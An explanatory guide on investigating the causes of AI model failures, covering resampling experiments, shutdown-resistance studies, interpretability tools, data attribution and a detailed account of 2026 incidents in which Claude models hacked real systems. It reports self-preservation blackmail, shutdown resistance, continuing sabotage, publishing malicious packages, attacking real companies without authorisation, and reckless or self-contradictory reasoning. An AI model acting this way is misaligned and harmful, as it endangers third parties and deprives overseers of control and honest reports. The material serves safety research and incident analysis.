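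Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) applied this to ten hard maths problems that a small DeepSeek model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with reasoning that averaged 144 sentences. They ran the model 100 times with a given sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there. They then set aside the reruns in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, because these reveal little about what happens without it.

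To score a sentence's importance, they compared the spread of answers with and without it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(a) is the share of reruns giving answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it, the divergence is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)) over all the answers. It is zero when the sentence makes no difference to those shares. Removing the law firm's notes would score about 0.19, using natural logarithms.

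Sentences in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step tended to matter more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Each base-16 digit normally takes four, so the model was working towards 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation.

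A visible mistake can likewise be almost inevitable by the time the model writes it. In the rent memo, a plan to support every point with a decision might matter more than the sentence containing the false name. Testing each of 144 sentences with 100 reruns would take more than 14,000 partial runs. An investigator can avoid most of these by restarting from a few widely spaced points and looking more closely only where the error rate jumps.

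An idea may also come back after someone removes it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly until it did not return. They used a scenario from earlier Anthropic research, in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and did 100 reruns for every sentence.

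Some sentences in the reasoning looked like motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These were the easiest kind to remove, usually taking one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (divergence scores of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences planning the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues think the talk of survival was more a rationalisation than a cause, although they acknowledge that a motive could operate inside a model without appearing in its text. Someone who had only read the transcripts would probably have named self-preservation as the cause.

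How an investigator edits the reasoning also affects the result. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other runs, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion, where the model changed its plan about 65 per cent of the time after a handwritten sentence and 67 per cent after one of its own. Still, an idea may be influential even if a handwritten edit expressing it has no effect.

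Another of their experiments shows why a rerun should start before the suspected cause appears. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and had the model finish. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So the law firm has to start its rerun before the assistant reads the colleague's notes. If it deletes the notes but keeps the reasoning that followed them, some of the notes' influence will remain.

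### A dispute about shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. One explanation was a drive to survive. That July, in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the more ordinary explanation that the models' instructions conflicted and did not make clear which took priority.

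In the team's version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a command to fetch maths problems one at a time. The third problem came with a notice that the next use of the command would shut the model down before it could submit its answers. The team ran 1,000 episodes under each of five conditions and counted how often the model used the command straight away.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
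|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, with no advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance warning that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes the behaviour look worse than it was, because the team counted any other action as non-compliance, including saving work or trying to submit answers early. The last row is especially informative because the team removed the conflict but left the instructions ambiguous, and the resistance still disappeared, as their explanation predicts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three conditions, over 500 episodes each. However, the step from 84 to 100 per cent involved more than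 one change. The new message also told the model to keep using the command, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing.

Palisade found that clearer wording reduced resistance without ending it. Palisade's wording also worked less well when the DeepMind team tried it in its own set-up. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, also found that the instruction's clarity and position affected resistance. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording.

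A commenter on the post also objected to the team's reasoning, arguing that the model may well have worked out that shutdown would obstruct its goal, and that a firm instruction merely outweighed this. One of the investigators replied that pursuing the user's task was enough to explain the results, without any general drive to survive. They agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how worrying the task-based explanation is.

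The objection applies to ordinary investigations too, because a change can stop an error without reversing what caused it. Suppose the firm adds a line telling the assistant to leave a gap when it finds no case, and invented decisions fall from 40 in 100 to 2 in 100. The line is a good corrective action, and its absence counts as a root cause under the working definition. But the model's tendency to invent decisions may be unchanged, and could reappear in client letters drafted from a different template.

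### Changing many things at once

A result found by changing one thing at a time in a single scenario may not hold in others. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tried to address this with a large study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The study used 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. It varied 12 features of these workplaces, including whether the model had a stated goal and whether people would review its actions.

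Each run set the 12 features at random and independently, so all 628,653 runs, across 23 models, could provide information about every feature. A regression then separated the features' effects by modelling the logarithm of the odds of misbehaviour as a baseline plus one term per feature. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Going from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 33 to 50 per cent, so changes from different starting points can be compared on the same scale. In the law firm's experiment, the notes multiplied the odds of an invented decision by about 4.9.

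UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports more modest effects. Giving a model a goal, or a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, raised the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Instructions to avoid actions people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure, also had comparatively large effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the models were calculating consequences, because this feature was often less obvious in the text than a threat or a conflict.

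Even with this much data, a measured effect can have an innocent explanation. In one setting, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no conflict of goals, but often didn't when there was one. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models were often asking the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a tense situation.

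Their paper also describes a problem with studying rare errors this way. The models hardly ever misbehaved at first, so the researchers adjusted the scenarios until they did. Suppose someone adjusts a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The drop may not show that the threat mattered, because the adjustments suited that exact version and almost any change would have made misbehaviour less frequent. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by trying out their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

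A law firm could make the same mistake by removing each of 20 documents in turn and blaming the one whose removal led to the fewest errors. Some of that document's apparent effect will be luck, so the firm should repeat the comparison with fresh runs before it acts. It should never count the original memo among the reruns, because the firm chose that memo for being faulty.

### Where reruns can mislead

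Removing one cause may have no effect when another is sufficient alone. Suppose a different memo's notes contain a false case name and its template requires a citation for every point. The unchanged request produces 40 errors in 100 runs. Removing only the notes lowers that to 38, and removing only the citation requirement lowers it to 37, so the firm might conclude that neither matters. It would discover the problem only by removing both, which lowers the count to four. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their sentence scores do not fully handle such cases, and the regression in *Propensity Inference* has no terms for combinations of features. Testing pairs is manageable for three or four possible causes but quickly becomes impractical for more.

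With agents, earlier misbehaviour left in the transcript can distort the result. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models as research assistants. None sabotaged the research spontaneously. When the models took over a task history in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. Recent activity can also weaken an instruction. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it came last, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. An investigator who restarts a run after the first bad step is therefore partly measuring the model's tendency to continue what is already under way.

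Models may also notice that someone has altered their text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) presents evidence that trained chat models recognise their own writing and react to it. Such reactions are hard to measure because, as *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model that refuses to continue a sinister passage may have detected the tampering or may just object to the content. Either reaction could make an edited rerun differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the cause under investigation.

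Finally, the model may treat the rerun as a test. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of non-compliant episodes without an advance warning, and in 89 per cent of those with the first version of the warning. All four models in the UK AISI sabotage tests could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to. The change under study can itself make the rerun look like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts made Claude models more likely to remark that they were being tested, so part of a feature's effect may come from making the scenario look artificial.

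These last problems are most serious for agents, because rerunning their work requires simulated websites, colleagues and tool results. A memo is much easier to rerun. The firm can give the assistant the same request and, if it stored the search results, the same results too. The assistant then has little way to tell the hundredth run from the first.

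## Looking inside the model and back at its training

Rerunning the model can show that a colleague's notes make it invent decisions more often, but not how it gets from the notes to a false name or why training left it prone to inventing one. Investigating those questions requires access to the model's internal activity or its training data, which usually only the developer has.

### Features and attribution graphs

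As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a single unit of the network typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They find out what a feature represents by reading passages in which it is active. If the passages are all about Texas, for example, they label the feature "Texas".

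In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. For a given request, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows showing how each one affects the others and the next token. They then removed the weakest features and grouped similar ones by hand. For the request to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make "Austin" more likely.

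The graph describes a substitute model built out of features, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by altering the original model's activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones, and replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to Sacramento. This is the same kind of experiment as removing the notes from the law firm's request, but it changes the model's activity instead of the text.

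### How a familiar name can lead to a fabrication

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study invented answers. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it had no record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default whenever a user addressed the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered correctly. The researchers then switched on the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

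The researchers wanted to explain a false attribution. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several familiar-name features were active in the Karpathy case, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they partly suppressed the default of declining. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model eventually declined the Karpathy request too. His name was familiar enough to override the default, although the model did not have the information requested. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a plausible continuation.

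*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported similar signals for known and unknown names. Altering them could make a model refuse questions about known people or invent details about unknown ones. The account is still incomplete. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the experiments needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

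The false citation in the rent memo could have a similar cause. A well-known court or legal doctrine might be familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model has no suitable decision to cite. The experiments did not cover legal citations, but the law firm can test this idea without seeing inside the model. If it is right, requests that mention well-known courts should produce more invented decisions than otherwise similar requests about obscure courts, for which the assistant should more often report that it found nothing.

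### Comparing faulty outputs with sound ones

Drawing a graph for every faulty output would be slow. If the same prompt produces both faulty and sound outputs, an investigator can look for features that favour the faulty ones over the sound ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their first model had been given extra training on inaccurate health information and then behaved badly on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

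The most direct test would be to reset each feature to its average level and see whether the bad answer became less likely. With about two million features this was too expensive, so they estimated the effect as

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many texts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the answer's loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, changes with the activation. A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted each feature's score for the good answer from its score for the bad one and kept the 100 features with the largest differences. They then steered a model by turning these features up or down while it wrote new answers, and had GPT-5 grade the results.

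These features were more likely to change the behaviour than features chosen only because they were more active in the faulty model. The researchers repeated the experiment with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both experiments. Turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent.

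Two errors that look unrelated in the transcripts may therefore share a cause, and an extent review that searched for only one of them would miss the other. Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in the original run. The estimate above is more direct evidence of what happened in that run, but it can be inaccurate when a feature's effect is not proportional to its activity.

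### Putting activations into words

An investigator who doesn't know what to look for may prefer a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools, each built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction. The reconstruction is usually scored as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the activations' variance, so 1 is perfect. Anthropic's tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

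The tool helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. One such request mentioned vodka, but the tool's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of another language. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the request into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

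The descriptions also contain many false statements. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about the text it was reading were plausible 64 per cent of the time when they concerned its theme, but only 24 per cent when they concerned details. The same post describes an outside test on a small Qwen model. Before the main training, the tool learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing, and the testers replaced these guesses with false ones. The resulting tool scored 0.68 for reconstruction, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normally trained version, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Even the normal version's claims were plausible only 7.6 per cent of the time. A good reconstruction score therefore does not show that a description is true, though the testers used a small model and little data, and larger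 tools may do better.

Investigators want to know what the model was treating as true, but claims about that are harder to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, then look for confirmation by other methods. The tool also writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so it is impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Most of the agent logs that Raj and colleagues studied were far longer.

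Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave AI investigators a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. With the new tool, the investigators could identify this root cause without seeing the training data. Investigators that could search only the pretraining documents, the general text a model first learns from, found the relevant documents almost immediately. Those with access to all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the fault came from a later stage of training and mostly searched there.

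### Which training examples made an output more likely

The purpose of data attribution is to identify the training examples behind an output. In principle, a developer could remove one example, train the model again and see whether the output became less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for every example in a large model's training data, so researchers estimate the result. The classical method uses influence functions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive for a training example z and a measured output M:

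influence = −∇M · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The term ∇L(z) gives the direction of weight change that most affects the example's loss, and ∇M does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, describes how the loss on the whole training set curves around the current weights, and therefore how far slightly more emphasis on one example would move them. If M is the loss on a false citation, a negative influence means that more emphasis on the example would make the citation more likely.

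The original formula worked poorly on neural networks because it requires that training has settled exactly at a minimum and that H can be inverted. Later versions estimate what would happen if the model stayed close to its present weights and predictions, and they use approximations of H that are practical for models with billions of weights. TracIn avoids H by comparing gradients at several saved stages of training. Datamodels are closer to a real experiment, because they are made by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a regression to the models' outputs. TRAK approximates this with much less computing. Barez and colleagues still list three unsolved problems, which are errors that build up over training, differences between training runs, and the memory and computing needed for frontier models.

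*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways researchers check these methods. They test whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets, which is practical only for models that take little compute to retrain, or whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test of the second kind, in which researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, pick out the facts it gets right only afterwards, and check whether the method finds the abstracts that state them. This is an imperfect test of cause because a model does not always learn a fact from the document that states it.

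Invented citations are particularly difficult for data attribution because there may be no document that contains the citation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated a passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, and the most influential training examples were translated celebrity news with nothing about dogs or frisbees. By analogy, the most influential examples for the false citation might be thousands of good law reports from which the model learned what a citation looks like, and a developer could not sensibly remove those.

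OLMoTrace, a simpler tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays the documents that contain them (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). A sorted index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data is public, and other developers could apply it to their own data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer.

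If the false case name turned up in such a search, the model might have copied someone else's mistake. Finding no match would make it more likely that the model had invented the name, but would not prove it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source of longer code snippets first once the variables were renamed.

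*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of these methods. So far, a targeted search of the data has sometimes been enough. In the language-switching case, the researchers already suspected a cause and looked for matching examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search for unwanted correlations in the public training data of another model, Tulu-3. The search revealed that maths questions in a particular format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

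### Why Claude chose blackmail

Anthropic investigated blackmail by Claude, a behaviour that no single training example seemed likely to explain. In the test scenario, an AI assistant can blackmail the executive who plans to wipe it. Macar and colleagues later used the same scenario on open models. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the executive in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, a short public account by Anthropic.

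Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out three possible explanations in a longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other skills. Or safety training might not have covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave. They concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible. Almost all the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test involved an agent using tools.

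Several experiments support this conclusion. In a related test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than the model's general expectations about AIs, although the rate under the name Claude was still high. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs before giving it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic also ran a smaller version of its later training stages on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour should have risen if those stages were the source, but it fell slightly and then levelled off.

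The last experiment is stronger evidence against the first explanation than against the second. The smaller version focused on safety data, so it was very unlikely to reveal a side effect of training for other skills, such as coding.

In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source of the behaviour. The experiments can't support a claim that specific. Testing it directly would mean pretraining a model without the hostile text, which would be very expensive. Adding favourable stories doesn't test it directly, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model most likely learned these expectations from science fiction, and they are unsure which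 qualities of the new stories made the difference.

The evidence on remedies is firmer. The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A very different set of examples, in which the AI advised users facing an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on favourable stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

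Training a model on scenarios close to the test may also improve its score without fixing its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios like the test. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation, which is encouraging. But Haiku 4.5 had also trained on similar scenarios, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. Anthropic has since reported other failures by frontier models in simulated workplaces, including altered records and a hidden code change.

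### Why models guess at all

The familiar-name account explains why the model answered the question about Karpathy instead of declining, but not why models tend to invent answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that they do so because both their training and their scoring reward guessing.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a sentence beginning "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" will probably continue with the name of a sport. Naming a sport is therefore a better prediction than "I don't know", even if the model has never encountered Batkin. Later training can discourage such guesses, but a scoring system may encourage them again.

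Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If the test deducts half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.2 points on average. With a penalty of p points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p), which is one third when p is 0.5.

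This account gives a reason to expect invented citations from many models, especially on points of law where they have little information, but it cannot identify what caused the one in the rent memo. Incentives also leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. The small models that Feng and colleagues trained with identical rewards differed widely in how often they admitted failure.

### What developers can change and customers can learn

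| Explanation | What the developer can change | What a customer who rents the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| A feature was active when it should not have been | Monitor the feature, or suppress it and check for side effects | Test the explanation's predictions with reruns |
| Particular training examples were faulty | Repair or remove them and train again | Report the pattern, and ask the developer to search its data |
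| Safety training did not cover the situation | Add varied examples that include the reasons for good behaviour | Test the next version on its own tasks |
| Scoring rewarded guesses | Penalise wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance | Use the same scoring when choosing a model or template |

An ordinary interface gives the customer the model's text but not its activations, weights or training data. Neither the law firm nor a consultant it hires can therefore draw an attribution graph of the run that produced the false citation. The firm could study a different model whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for several of these, but findings from one model may not hold for another. If the firm ran such a model for its own work, it would have access to the activations. To trace outputs to training data as well, it would need a model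 like OLMo, whose developer has published the data.

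## A full investigation: the Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. Anthropic published an explanation in July, then withdrew it six weeks later and described the experiments that had changed its view. The inquiry applied nearly all the methods described so far to the same few transcripts, so the methods' results can be compared directly.

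### The events and the first explanation

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. Anthropic told the models in these exercises that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, a week after it began searching old transcripts for such cases.

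Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs of another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and in one run it deleted a user's account. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut down on schedule. It then broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it recognised the company as real. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

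According to the July explanation, the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, arguably reasonably, because they had been told to attack and assured that they were offline. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment is whether a model acts as its developers intend, including respecting limits.) Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

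This explanation relied mainly on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as a simulation. But some of that reasoning was awkward for the explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its first reading. It regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", explaining that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The misconfigured connection still counts as a root cause, because none of the incidents would have happened without it. But Anthropic now added two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing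 a task even when this could do harm).

### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed each tool result from the run, without context, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies classified 79 per cent of the results as real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or after about 1 per cent of actions. It attributed 72 per cent of the results to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

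The comparison is not quite like for like, because the fresh copies were answering a direct question and had not read the assurance that there was no internet access. A careful reasoner who had read it would also have started sceptical, but scepticism should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs multiply the odds of the real internet by 4⁵, or 1,024, making it about ten times as likely as a simulation.

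Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, around action 70 of 1,881, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later rose to about 40 per cent after a compaction, in which the harness replaces a long transcript with a summary. An earlier compaction had not had this effect.

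The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, and in 27 per cent when the question was described as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, but Anthropic does not consider the effect large. Inviting the model to answer in private may also encourage it to confess even if it has nothing to confess.

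When the model admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it reversed itself and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. It had received no new evidence, so at least one of the two answers was not an honest report of its estimate.

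Tools for reading the model's activations gave weaker support. In its reasoning for 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of those actions, the tool that puts activations into words indicated that the environment was real. The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing. But in those answers the model was arguing that it was in a simulation, so the description may only summarise the text. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own.

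### What changed its actions

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it took its targets to be simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript and resampling five turns from two early points. At the first, the model was still exploring, and at the second, it was about to commit to publishing the package.

With signs of the real internet added at the second point, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent without them. But it still acted outside its assigned environment about 45 per cent of the time, roughly the same rate as when the added evidence suggested a simulation or when no evidence was added. In one rerun, it wrote that it might be looking at the real package index or "a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless".

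When a line in the latest tool result stated plainly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went on to publish the package by the original route. In 22 per cent of these reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. The model's beliefs about what was real therefore did affect its actions, but only when there was no room for doubt. Carrying on while acknowledging that the target may be real is closer to recklessness than to the honest mistake Anthropic described in July.

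The model's own recent activity also weakened the reminder of the task's limits described earlier. The reminder's success rate fell from 90 per cent to 55 after one turn and to 40 after three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity also affected how it interpreted new evidence.

The July report suggested that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reminder experiment makes that less certain, because in a run of many hours, an instruction given at the start is soon far behind the latest action. But Anthropic inserted its reminders near harmful actions, when the model was already committed to a plan. An earlier instruction might have worked better by preventing the plan from forming.

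### Different causes in the other models

Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation, because it recognised that the company was real. In answer to follow-up questions during the attack, it said the company was real 89 per cent of the time, but it also said it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. When asked how likely different explanations were, it gave an average probability of 47 per cent to an arrangement between the company and the organisers of the exercise. When the investigators asked who exactly had granted permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

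Anthropic reran this case with three different additions to the transcript:

| Addition | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice in place, the model mostly limited itself to reading. Attempts to alter data, bypass a login or scan the system fell from about 21 per cent of reruns to 2 per cent. The main cause was therefore an unexamined assumption about permission. A corrective action that only made real systems easier to recognise would not have fixed the problem in Opus 4.7.

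The research model had tried harder to find out where it was, writing about 50,000 tokens while it tested whether the internet was real, but it misread the results. It treated 31 per cent of the evidence from this period as a sign of a real system, compared with 66 per cent for a fresh copy shown the items separately. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75 per cent of the time, so its original conclusion was not a rare accident.

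The model's decision to stop was largely luck. In reruns from that point, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When the company's name was fictitious, it never did. The model therefore needed evidence that the company was real in order to stop, but that evidence was seldom enough. The July report's encouraging comparison between models had rested on the single original run.

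One change to the instructions had a much larger effect. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. The lack of a way out looks like a further root cause, and organisations that use agents can provide one themselves. The January incident fits this explanation. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness, and the model tried seven more times.

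### Would newer models have done the same?

Anthropic also recreated the situation in new simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding environment. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

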